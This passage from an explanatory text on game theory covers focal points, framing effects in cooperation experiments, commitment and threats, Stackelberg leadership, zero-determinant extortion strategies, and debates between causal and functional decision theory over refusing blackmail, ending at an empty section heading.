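In Augenblick's data, the fallacy had almost disappeared among the most experienced bidders, who made a small profit on average. The site therefore depended on people who hadn't yet learned how the game worked.

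Swoopo had 2.5 million registered users and $32 million in revenue in 2008, but its parent company filed for bankruptcy in March 2011. Competition may have hurt Swoopo more than wiser bidders did, because penny auction sites are very cheap to copy. *Resource allocation with costly participation* (2011) reports that demand for such auctions stayed high after Swoopo closed, and Augenblick found that activity across competing sites had generally grown.

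### Names and announcements

Foresight is not enough when a game has several equilibria. In the stag hunt described earlier, a causal decision theorist chases the stag only if she is more than 60% sure that the other hunter will too, and CDT does not specify how sure she should be.

Suppose the hunters receive an invitation to a "stag day". Each hunter knows that the other has read the name too, so it can change what she expects the other to do, even though the animals are the same. If her estimate of the probability that the other will hunt the stag rises from 50% to 70%, she switches from hares to the stag. A landowner who wants to keep his deer could call the event a "hare day", which would be cheaper than paying the hunters for hares.

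An option that stands out in this way is a focal point, a term associated with the economist Thomas Schelling. People choose it because they expect others to choose it. The truth was a focal point for the blockchain voters in the P + epsilon attack until the attacker changed their payoffs. On the unmarked road, a painted arrow could get both drivers to keep left even if nobody enforced it.

An announcement can also work without a penalty to back it. The seller from the earlier example offers each of three buyers 1 to sign an exclusive contract. Signing costs a buyer 9 net of the payment, while refusing costs her 10 if both others sign and nothing otherwise. She should therefore sign only if she is more than 90% sure that both others will.

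The seller could announce that everyone is about to sign. He would want to say this even if it were false, so a careful buyer learns little from it. But she might still sign if she is confident the other two buyers will believe him. The announcement would influence buyers more if he had committed himself to acting on it, as in the threats discussed in the next section.

The name of a prisoner's dilemma such as the token trade should not change what a self-interested causal decision theorist does. A friendlier name might make Red more confident that Green will give, but she would still be $100 better off keeping her token.

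A game's name can matter if players care about more than money. Suppose Red would feel guilty about keeping her token if Green gave his, and the guilt is as bad for her as losing $150. She then prefers giving by $50 if Green gives, but still prefers keeping by $100 if he keeps, so she gives if she thinks he is more than two-thirds likely to give. Her guilt turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, so a name that makes her think Green is more likely to give can change her choice.

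### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

In an experiment that Liberman and colleagues published in 2004, people played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters called it the "Community Game" for some players and the "Wall Street Game" for others. According to *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, people who played the "Community Game" were more than twice as likely to cooperate as the others. People who tried to predict the players' choices greatly underestimated the effect of the name, and the players' reputations did not help to predict who would cooperate.

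Later experiments produced mixed results. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) collects the following comparisons. A positive number means people cooperated more when the game was called "Community". Differences are in percentage points for the prisoner's dilemmas and as a share of each person's money for the group contribution game.

| Year | Game | Other name | Participants | Difference |
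|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Prisoner's dilemma, seven rounds | Wall Street | 48 | +34.6 |
| 2009 | Group contributions, one round | Stock Exchange | 93 | −0.5 |
| 2012 | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | Stock Market | 448 | +18.5 |
| 2015 | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | Banker | 52 | −8.9 |
| 2020 | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | Stock Exchange | 204 | +10.7 |

In the two largest experiments, the name "Community" increased cooperation, but by much less than in the original study of 48 people, which probably overestimated the usual effect. Experiments that compared a suggestive name with a neutral one mostly found no significant difference.

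*Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) helps to explain why a game's name can matter. The name's effect vanished when the players moved one after the other. A second player who has seen the first player's move doesn't need a name to help her guess it. The effect also vanished when only one of the two players controlled her own action. If "Community" had simply made people want to be kind, it should have worked in these versions too. The researchers concluded that the name acts as a coordination device by changing what people expect of each other.

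Researchers have also tried different names for the dictator game, where one person divides some money and the other has no say, so the dictator doesn't need to predict anyone's behaviour. *Investigating Dishonesty* notes that Dreber and colleagues found no effect of framing in this game. But it cites another experiment in which describing the game in terms of taxes affected people's choices, perhaps because it reminded American participants of their political loyalties. Some descriptions may therefore change what people want as well as what they expect others to do.

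*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also reports a new experiment with 188 people in Zurich. Players in groups of four received 20 points each and could put any number of them into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group, so each point a player contributed returned only 0.4 points to her. Contributing nothing was therefore the dominant strategy for anyone who cared only about her own points.

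When people played once, the game's name made no significant difference to their contributions, which averaged 11.19 points in the "Community Game" and 11.48 in the "Wall Street Game". They then played ten rounds, with new groups each time. Contributions over those rounds again averaged 11.19 in the "Community Game", but averaged 7.44 in the "Wall Street Game", where contributions fell from about 10.5 in the first round to 4.6 in the last.

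Players' expectations also diverged over the ten rounds. On average, they expected others to contribute 11.85 points under "Community" and 9.02 under "Wall Street". A small initial difference may have grown as players responded to what others contributed. But the experimenters ran only two sessions under each name, and players in the same session influenced each other, so the results are less certain than if each participant had decided independently.

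A rule-setter can't be sure whether a game's name will raise or lower contributions. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), where some players contributed before others, people gave significantly more when the game was called "Wall Street" than when it was called "Community". The difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected of each other.

Players may also name a game themselves. When researchers introduced a group contribution game to the Orma people of Kenya, the participants recognised it as a "harambee" game, after a local institution for contributing to the good of the group.

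## Threats by a player who can commit

Buyers can ignore a seller who merely announces that everyone is about to sign, but they would have to take him more seriously if he had visibly bound himself to act on his words. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up some of his own options, as long as the other side sees him do it.

In Schelling's example, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows this. He wants to pay only $16,000, but she won't believe him if he says this is his limit. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would now gain $3,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. If the seller would rather sell for $16,000 than keep the house, she has to accept.

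The bet works only if nobody can cancel it. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refused, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling notes that the buyer could prevent this by betting with so many people that negotiating with them all would be impractical.

Union leaders can do something similar without a contract. If they persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would accept less than $2, they may lose their positions by accepting $1.60. An employer who knows this has to take the demand for $2 more seriously.

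### Pay 40 or lose 100

Suppose a threatener demands 40 from a target and says he will make her lose 100 if she refuses. He would lose 10 by carrying out the threat.

| | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | +40 | −40 |
| She refuses and he carries out the threat | −10 | −100 |
| She refuses and he does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the threatener can't commit himself, the threat fails. Once the target has refused, he treats her refusal as fixed, as a causal decision theorist. Harming her can no longer cause her to pay and would cost him 10, so he does nothing. The target works this out by backward induction and refuses, since she expects refusing to cost her nothing and paying to cost her 40.

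Now suppose the threatener first deposits 20 with a lawyer, who will give the money to charity if the target refuses and the threatener doesn't carry out the threat. The target sees the contract. After a refusal, carrying out the threat would cost the threatener 10 and doing nothing would cost him 20, so under CDT he should now carry it out.

The target can't undo the contract, so she treats it as fixed. Paying will cause her to lose 40 and refusing will cause her to lose 100, so she pays. The threatener could predict that signing would cause her to pay, so signing was the right choice for him under CDT. He gains 40, gets his deposit back and never has to harm anyone, just as Dal Bó's developer never had to pay the $100 she promised.

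Both players followed CDT with and without the contract, which changed only what the threatener stood to lose by doing nothing. An evidential decision theorist who had seen the contract would also pay, since refusing would be a sure sign that she was about to lose 100. The next section is about whether a target can do better with a policy of not giving in.

Schelling compares such commitments to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who had the final opportunity to prevent an accident. If one driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the other driver sees this, only the second can prevent a crash. The threatener's contract likewise leaves the target with the last chance to avoid a result that is bad for both.

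### When the target doubts the threat or commits first

If the target thinks the threatener will carry out his threat with probability r, she expects to lose 100r by refusing, so she pays only if r is above 40%. If she doubts him, he could threaten more harm. A threat of 400 would work if she thought he was more than 10% likely to carry it out. Schelling points out that the threatener doesn't have to carry out a threat that succeeds, so a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe.

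The threatener may have doubts too. If he commits and the target refuses, he loses 10, so committing is worthwhile only if he thinks she is more than 20% likely to pay.

Signing the contract doesn't help him if the target can't tell whether he has signed. It can't cause her to pay, and it will make him lose 10 if she refuses. A causal decision theorist therefore gains nothing by signing, and loses slightly if the lawyer charges a fee. A target who understands this will conclude that he probably hasn't signed, and will refuse.

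A threatener can also commit too late. Suppose the target has already signed her own contract, under which she forfeits 70 if she gives in to a threat. Paying would now cost her 110, more than the 100 she would lose by refusing. If the threatener sees her contract before signing his own, he has no reason to sign, so she has protected herself by making one of her own options worse.

If each signs without knowing what the other has done, she loses 100 and he loses 10. Schelling describes a similar problem for negotiators who bargain by post. Each may sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, leaving them committed to incompatible positions.

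A threatener also has to be able to communicate his threat to the target. Schelling suggested discouraging kidnapping with a law that would immediately confine the victim's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper couldn't ask them for a ransom, though he called the idea "perhaps impractical". But being unreachable doesn't help the target if the threatener has already committed himself.

Someone who controls the agenda can sometimes introduce a threat about a separate issue. If two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, one might threaten a punitive tariff on some other product. The other country can protect itself by sending representatives who have authority to discuss only cheese and cars.

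### How much a leader can gain

Game theorists use the word "leader" for a player who commits to a strategy before the other player, the follower, chooses a best reply. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the leader's advantage with this game, where the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower chooses Left | Follower chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
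| **Leader chooses Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower choose simultaneously, Up is dominant for the leader. The follower expects this and chooses Left, so each gets 1. If the leader visibly commits to Down, the follower prefers Right, so the leader gets 2. He gains by committing to an act that would be irrational under CDT if he were still free to choose.

The leader can do even better by committing to a lottery. If he chooses Down with probability 51% and Up otherwise, the follower still prefers Right, which gives her 0.51 on average, while Left gives her 0.49. The leader then averages 2.49. He can get as close as he likes to 2.50 by bringing the probability of Down closer to 50%.

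In general, the most a leader can hope for is

L = max a(x, y), over all strategies x and all best replies y to x

Here a(x, y) is the leader's payoff, and x can be a lottery over his acts. L is at least as high as his payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because he could commit to his part of that equilibrium and the follower's part would still be a best reply.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove a stronger result that also covers correlated equilibria, in which each player receives a random recommendation and neither gains by disobeying it. When payoffs tie exactly, the leader can face a range of possible outcomes, and the guarantee then applies to the range as a whole.

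The guarantee holds only if the leader can commit to a lottery. In matching pennies, a leader who commits to heads will lose, but one who commits to flipping the coin does as well as in the simultaneous game. In the threat game, the threatener could commit to a lottery with a 41% chance of harming the target if she refuses. The target would still pay, and the threatener would risk less if she refused by mistake.

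The theorem is also limited to two players. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more. The leader's commitment then leaves the followers with a game to play among themselves, and the outcome of that game may be bad for the leader.

The follower also has to observe the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight errors in observation can eliminate the leader's advantage. Suppose the follower in Conitzer's game gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If she were certain that he had chosen Down, she would dismiss a report of Up as an error and choose Right anyway. But then the leader would do better by choosing Up, so she would be wrong to be certain. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the original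 one, where each gets 1.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that if players can randomise and errors are rare, another equilibrium always exists close to the leader's preferred outcome. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on students in Berlin. Their game had the same structure as Conitzer's, and a successful commitment raised the leader's payoff from 3.20 to 4.80 German marks. When 1% of signals were wrong, the number of leaders who made the committing move rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. When 10% were wrong, it rose from 7 to 14. Most followers responded as the leaders hoped, so occasional errors did not destroy the leaders' advantage in practice.

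In theory, a small cost of observing the leader's choice can have the same effect as observation errors. A follower who is already sure of the choice won't pay to check it, and *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games the players then get the same payoffs as if the choice were invisible. But *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that commitment can keep its full value in a contest where the follower decides how precise an observation to buy.

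### Golden Balls

On the game show *Golden Balls*, two finalists each secretly chose a ball marked "split" or "steal". Radiolab's *The Golden Rule* (2014) revisits an episode with the contestants Nick Corrigan and Ibrahim Hussein, who were playing for £13,600. Under the rules, Ibrahim could win these amounts:

| | Nick splits | Nick steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Ibrahim splits** | £6,800 | £0 |
| **Ibrahim steals** | £13,600 | £0 |

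Stealing is weakly dominant. Neatorama's *Game Theory in Action in a Game Show* (2012) notes that the game resembles a prisoner's dilemma but isn't one. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player whose opponent defects does strictly better by defecting too, but if Nick steals, Ibrahim gets nothing whatever he chooses.

Nick used this tie by telling Ibrahim that he would definitely steal and promising to give him half the money after the show. The Society Pages observes that the show's rules didn't include this option but couldn't prevent it. If Ibrahim believed that Nick would steal, then stealing was worth nothing to him, and splitting was worth £6,800 multiplied by the chance that Nick would keep his promise. Even a 1% chance made splitting worth £68.

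Ibrahim proposed that they both split instead, but Nick refused. According to *Heart of Gold*, the unedited argument lasted about 45 minutes. Ibrahim finally chose to split, and when they opened the balls, it turned out that Nick had too.

Nick hadn't committed himself to stealing, and would have left with nothing if Ibrahim had stolen. Suppose Ibrahim had thought there was a 10% chance that Nick would split. Stealing would then have been worth an expected £1,360 to Ibrahim. Splitting would have been worth £680 plus his expected share of the money if Nick stole, so it would have been the better choice only if he thought Nick was at least 11% likely to keep his promise to share.

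The tie also made revenge cheap for Ibrahim. If he had been sure that Nick would steal and had seen a 1% chance that Nick would keep his promise, stealing too would have cost Nick the whole £13,600 and Ibrahim an expected £68.

The same tactic would usually fail in a true prisoner's dilemma. In the token trade, Red could announce that she will keep her token, and promise Green half of the resulting $300 if he gives her his token. Green can guarantee himself $100 by keeping it, so he should give it to her only if he is more than two-thirds sure that she will pay him the $150.

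Nick and Ibrahim could have avoided relying on a promise by flipping a coin just before they chose. On heads, Nick would split and Ibrahim would steal, and on tails they would do the reverse. The loser would gain nothing by stealing too, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and each player would win £6,800 on average. It relies on the same tie between splitting and stealing, so if Red and Green tried it, the loser would keep his token.

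### Extortion in a repeated game

A threatener who can't sign a contract may be able to rely on his reputation. Schelling suggests dividing a large threat into many small ones. Instead of demanding 40 at once, the threatener could demand 4 on ten occasions, each time threatening a punishment that would leave the victim 10 worse off and himself 1 worse off. Punishing the first refusal would lose him 1 but might gain him 4 on each of the next nine occasions, so a causal decision theorist can carry out the punishment for the sake of its later effects. But if both players know that the tenth occasion is the last, the plan fails by backward induction, as cooperation did in the ten-round token trade.

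In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found a less obvious kind of pressure in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Red can adopt a rule that forces a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever Green does:

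αs(Red) + βs(Green) + γ = 0

Red's rule determines the constants α, β and γ. Press and Dyson call such rules zero-determinant strategies, after the algebra they use to derive them. An extortionate strategy enforces

s(Red) − 1 = χ × (s(Green) − 1)

The 1 is what each player gets when neither cooperates, and χ is the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, Red's average gain above 1 is three times Green's. She only has to remember the last round:

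| Last round | Red's gain minus three times Green's | Chance that Red cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only Red cooperated | −13 | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only Green cooperated | +7 | 7/26 (27%) |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson use determinants to prove that this works, but there is a simpler explanation. Red starts from a 100% chance of cooperating if she cooperated last time and 0% if she defected, then adds 1/26 for each point in the middle column. After mutual cooperation, for example, the column's value is −4, so her chance of cooperating is 1 − 4/26 = 11/13. Over a long game, these adjustments must cancel out, because her rate of cooperation can't rise above 100% or fall below zero. The middle column therefore averages zero, so her average gain is three times his.

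Green can still influence how much they both get:

| Green's behaviour | Green's average | Red's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates half the time at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Green can't raise his own score without raising Red's by three times as much. If he defects after mutual cooperation, he gains in that round, but Red becomes less likely to cooperate in the next. Press and Dyson show that his best reply is to cooperate every time. Red then cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven and defects in the other four. Green averages 1.91 per round instead of the 3 he would get if both always cooperated. Remembering more of the game's history doesn't help him.

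A causal decision theorist in Green's position cooperates for the sake of later rounds, as in the repeated token trade. He treats Red's rule as fixed, much as the target did the threatener's contract. If Red is too greedy, though, he has little reason to cooperate, because as the extortion factor rises, her best score approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1. A factor of 1 allows equal scores, and one rule with this factor is tit for tat, in which Red copies Green's last move.

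Red also needs to commit to the rule. If Green were certain to keep cooperating, Red could get 5 a round by always defecting, so a causal decision theorist in her position who was free to change her strategy would be tempted to abandon the rule. Green might also refuse to cooperate, hoping to get better terms from her. He would lose 0.91 a round by refusing, and she would lose 2.73. If ten rounds of refusal persuaded her to cooperate fairly, he would recover his losses within nine more rounds. But if she has set her strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", he gains nothing by refusing.

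*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* explains that economists already knew that repeated games have many equilibria in which one player earns more than the other. The surprise was that such a simple rule could guarantee that its user earns at least as much as her opponent.

### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students in Germany each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing that their opponent was a computer or how long the game would last. Some programs were extortionate, and the strongest used an extortion factor of 3. Others were generous. They also enforced a linear relation between the scores, but let the human do at least as well as the program. In theory, every student would have earned the most by always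 cooperating.

| Program | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strong extortion | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played. Students facing the strongest one averaged only about €0.13 a round. But the generous programs earned more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds against generous programs and 34.2% against extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one out of 30 facing generous ones.

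Refusing to cooperate hurt the students too. Against the strongest extortioner, a student who cooperated 10% less often lost about €0.011 a round and cost the program €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues regard these refusals as costly punishment, and more than half of the participants said that concern for equality influenced their decisions.

Some students may have refused without noticing the unequal split. The extortionate programs began by defecting and never cooperated after a round in which both players defected, whereas the generous programs began by cooperating. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time if their opponent had just cooperated and 22.0% if it hadn't. Anyone who copied an extortionate program's last move would never have started cooperating.

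In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, researchers told people that they were playing a computer and let the games run longer. Once the players had learned how the game worked, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, so extortion earned more. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. This fits Press and Dyson's account, since people have less reason to hold out against an opponent they know won't change its strategy.

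Human extortioners can also do well if they have power over their partners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players who could replace their partners behaved extortionately. They averaged 27.1 cents, while the other 16 averaged 22.1. The extortioners' partners averaged only 16.1 cents, but they cooperated at least as often as the partners of the other 16.

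## Refusing threats

In the last section, a target paid 40 because the threatener had bound himself to make her lose 100 if she refused. Carrying out the threat would have cost him 10. He has to carry out only the threats that fail, so his profits depend on how many targets refuse. If a share r of them refuse and he always carries out his threats, his average gain from each threat is

40(1 − r) − 10r

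This is positive as long as r is below 0.8, so he can make money even if three-quarters of his targets refuse.

### One target and a crowd

If the threatener can see how likely a particular target is to refuse, r is her own probability of refusing, and he leaves her alone if it is above 80%. She doesn't have to refuse every time. If she would pay 19% of the time, he would still lose 0.5 on average by threatening her.

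Now suppose he faces 100 targets and can't tell them apart:

| Targets who would refuse | His total gain from threatening everyone | Average loss per target if he does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 64 |
| 79 | 50 | 87.4 |
| 81 | −50 | 88.6 |

In the last row he makes no threats, so nobody loses anything. In the rows before it, each extra refusal increases the targets' total loss. A target who switches from paying to refusing loses another 60, unless her refusal is the one that makes threats unprofitable.

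Most targets are somewhere between these extremes, because threateners can guess their dispositions but make mistakes. Suppose a target who would pay receives a threat with probability p, and one who would refuse receives it with probability e. Paying then costs 40p on average and refusing costs 100e, so refusing is the better policy if

e < 0.4p

In other words, refusers must attract less than 40% as many threats as payers.

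### Refusing after the threat arrives

A causal decision theorist can agree with all this and still pay when a threat arrives, because by then her choice can't prevent the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares use a case called mechanical blackmail to argue that paying is a mistake. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her target $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She can perfectly predict whether the target would pay, and she runs the program only if the target would.

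Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay the blackmailer $1,000, because the program will otherwise cost them $1,000,000. The blackmailer runs the program because she predicts that they will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both would have paid beforehand for a way to commit to refusing.

An FDT agent refuses to pay even after she receives the blackmail letter. She reasons that the blackmailer's prediction depends on the same decision procedure she is now using. If that procedure leads her to pay, she loses $1,000, but if it leads her to refuse, the blackmailer foresees this and never runs the program.

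The argument doesn't require a perfect predictor. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. An FDT agent would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, but this looks like a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110 on average.)

Soares and Levinstein (2017) also defend FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, but acknowledge that a full theory would have to explain when two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. This question matters for ordinary blackmail because a blackmailer who judges people by how nervous they look isn't running their algorithms, and it is unclear how far his guess depends on the target's reasoning.

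### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain she will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse. The victim might have avoided blackmail by being a different kind of person, but he says she can no longer choose to avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

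The two sides also measure success differently. Those who pay do better among people who have already received a threat, but refusers may do better when the comparison includes people whom blackmailers leave alone. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he prefers to judge a theory by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about.

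Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does well in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. It would be unfair, for example, to punish someone just for following FDT. Schwarz replies that this notion of fairness already favours FDT. A causal decision theorist could call a problem unfair if its outcome also depends on an earlier prediction that the agent can no longer influence.

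A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that an FDT agent can't receive the threat if the blackmailer never makes mistakes. The reader added that if mistakes are possible but rare, the agent seldom receives the threat and still comes out ahead on average. Schwarz answered that he had meant the case with rare mistakes, and that average success in a population doesn't show which choice is right.

Another reader relayed the reply that the victim may be only a hypothetical version of herself in the blackmailer's prediction, in which case refusing would save the real version from blackmail. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version. If a blackmailer ran a simulation realistic enough to leave the victim unsure whether she was real, CDT might also tell her to refuse, because a refusal inside the simulation would cause the blackmailer to drop the plan. So this reply doesn't clearly count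 against CDT.

Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent with different desires. In the game where the threatener demands 40, suppose the target is so proud that giving in feels as bad as losing another 61. Paying is then as bad for her as losing 101, and refusing loses her 100, so she refuses. If threateners know how proud she is, they leave her alone. Her pride protects her without FDT, but this doesn't settle what an agent who cares only about money should do.

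### Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

Philosophers were arguing about similar cases well before FDT. David Gauthier, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), discusses a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A rich scholar will give you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The scholar is very good at detecting insincere intentions, but you keep the money whether or not you drink.

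By morning, drinking can only make you ill, so Kavka thinks it can't be rational. Gauthier disagrees, arguing that if drinking were irrational, a rational person couldn't sincerely intend to do it and would miss out on the million. He proposes, as a first approximation, that it is rational to honour a commitment if you expect your life to go at least as well as it would have gone had you never made one. Drinking passes this test because a million dollars is worth a day's illness.

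The test supports refusing some threats but not others. Suppose a target has committed to refusing threats, which has already deterred three threateners who would each have taken 40. A fourth threatens her by mistake. Refusing passes the test, because she will have lost 100 in all, compared with 160 if she had made no commitment and paid all four. But if this threat had come first, she would lose 100 by refusing and only 40 by paying, so under the test she should abandon the commitment. A threatener who meets a refusal should also back down, since he would lose 10 by carrying out the threat and would have lost nothing by never making it.

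Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that a disposition can be rational to acquire but irrational to act on. He imagines sharing a desert island with someone who keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave him. Neither can hide their dispositions, so Parfit protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the other person threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. If Parfit ignores this threat, they will both die.

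Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later said that a person need not stick to a disposition that has failed to make his life go better. Parfit then changed the example so that ignoring threats had already saved the threatened person's life, and a rescue party had just landed on the beach. On Gauthier's revised view, it would still be rational for this person to die over the coconut, because the disposition had done him more good than harm. Parfit thinks the disposition's past benefits give the person no reason to die now.

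In another of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can see that threats won't work. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This doesn't help to convince the robber, who already saw him take the drug. Parfit thinks it was rational to take the drug but not to burn the manuscripts.

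A causal decision theorist can accept Parfit's conclusion, because her theory tells her to acquire a useful disposition if she can, even if it will sometimes make her act irrationally. She disagrees with FDT mainly about what to do if she hasn't acquired one before she is threatened. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating FDT as a theory of commitment rather than a rival to CDT.

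### Preparing for threats in advance

A causal decision theorist can become a refuser in several ways. For example, she can sign a contract that makes giving in too expensive, as the target did in the last section, or delegate the decision to someone instructed never to pay. If she expects one threat and is certain that such a commitment would prevent it, the commitment is worth up to 40 to her.

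Or she can build a reputation for refusing. Refusing today costs her 60 more than paying but saves her 40 each time it deters a later threat, so it is worthwhile if she expects it to deter at least two. This reason to refuse is absent in Schwarz's example, where the victim is certain that nobody will blackmail her again.

These steps help only if the threatener can respond to them. Suppose that on Monday a threatener studies the target, predicts that she will pay and starts a machine that will harm her if she doesn't. On Tuesday, before she hears about the threat, she gets a chance to sign a contract never to give in. The contract would deter anyone who reads it before making a threat, but it can't stop the machine that is already running. If she signs, she will lose 100 to the machine instead of paying 40.

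A causal decision theorist would therefore want the contract to make an exception for threats that were already under way. An FDT agent might not, because if Monday's prediction was accurate enough, she would treat it as depending on the same reasoning she is using on Tuesday.

### Accepting unfair offers only some of the time

A proposer in the ultimatum game can put similar pressure on the other player. He offers 2 out of 10, and if she refuses, they both get nothing. A causal decision theorist who cares only about her own payoff accepts, so he keeps 8.

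She could instead commit herself to accepting such an offer only some of the time. If she accepts with probability a, he expects 8a. An equal split would give him 5, so a low offer doesn't pay if a is below 5/8, or 0.625. In general, if he offers x, the limit is

a < 5/(10 − x)

| Offer | She accepts with a probability below | Her average gain at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.3% | 3.33 |
| 3 | 71.4% | 2.14 |
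| 2 | 62.5% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 0.56 |

If she always refused unequal offers, she would deter a greedy proposer just as well, but she would get nothing whenever someone made one anyway. Accepting some of them limits that loss. Similarly, in the threat game, a target who pays 19% of the time loses 88.6 on average to a mistaken threat instead of 100.

The proposer has to know about the policy before he makes his offer, and the responder has to be able to stick to it. Once he has offered 2, a causal decision theorist who is free to choose will take it.

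The policy also helps when people honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose each player thinks they deserve 6 out of 10. He keeps 6 and offers her 4. She thinks he deserves only 4, so she accepts with a probability just below two-thirds, which gives him almost 4 on average and her almost 2.67. If she insisted on 6 and he refused, they would both get nothing. About a third of their deals still fail, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

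It can also be hard to say what counts as exploitation. Gauthier describes two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. The farmer at the far end proposes to stop helping with the stretch they both use, because she knows her neighbour will have to maintain it anyway. He replies that if she stops, he will let the lane fall into disrepair, which would harm them both. This fits Gauthier's definition of a threat, since the neighbour would harm himself by carrying it out. But he is defending an arrangement that seems fair, and if she followed a policy of refusing every threat, she would ignore him.

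### Commitment races

Suppose a threatener threatens everybody, whatever he expects them to do. Refusers then receive as many threats as payers, so refusing loses 100 instead of 40 without preventing any threats, and even an FDT agent would pay. A threatener can therefore gain by visibly committing to threaten everybody before he learns anything about his targets. The targets can gain by committing to refuse before he does. But as in the last section, both sides lose if neither sees the other's commitment in time.

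Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that "consequentialists", by which he means agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, can get caught in races to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. Such agents don't care whether somebody's past malice led to their current options, so they have no special reason to resist a bully who has already committed himself. Kokotajlo is partly concerned about advanced AI systems that can modify themselves.

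Suppose two players must divide 10. If neither commits, they split it equally. If only one commits to demanding 8, the other accepts 2. If both commit to demanding 8, they can't agree and get nothing.

| | Green waits | Green commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Red waits** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Red commits** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Red can commit first and Green sees it, Red gets 8, so each wants to commit first. If neither can see the other's choice, Red should commit as long as she thinks Green is less than 60% likely to commit. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits 60% of the time and gets 3.2 on average. They both commit, and get nothing, 36% of the time.

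Thinking longer might reveal a better deal, but it also gives the other player time to commit. Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit quickly is worse if the players can observe each other's reasoning, because then neither can bluff. He describes a board game in which a friend announced that he was committing to make Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move. Kokotajlo deliberately did not comply.

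A compulsory delay before commitments became binding would prevent some clashes. If Red and Green each saw that the other had demanded 8, they could both withdraw. But someone who could commit outside the system would still have an advantage.

### Making failed threats less harmful

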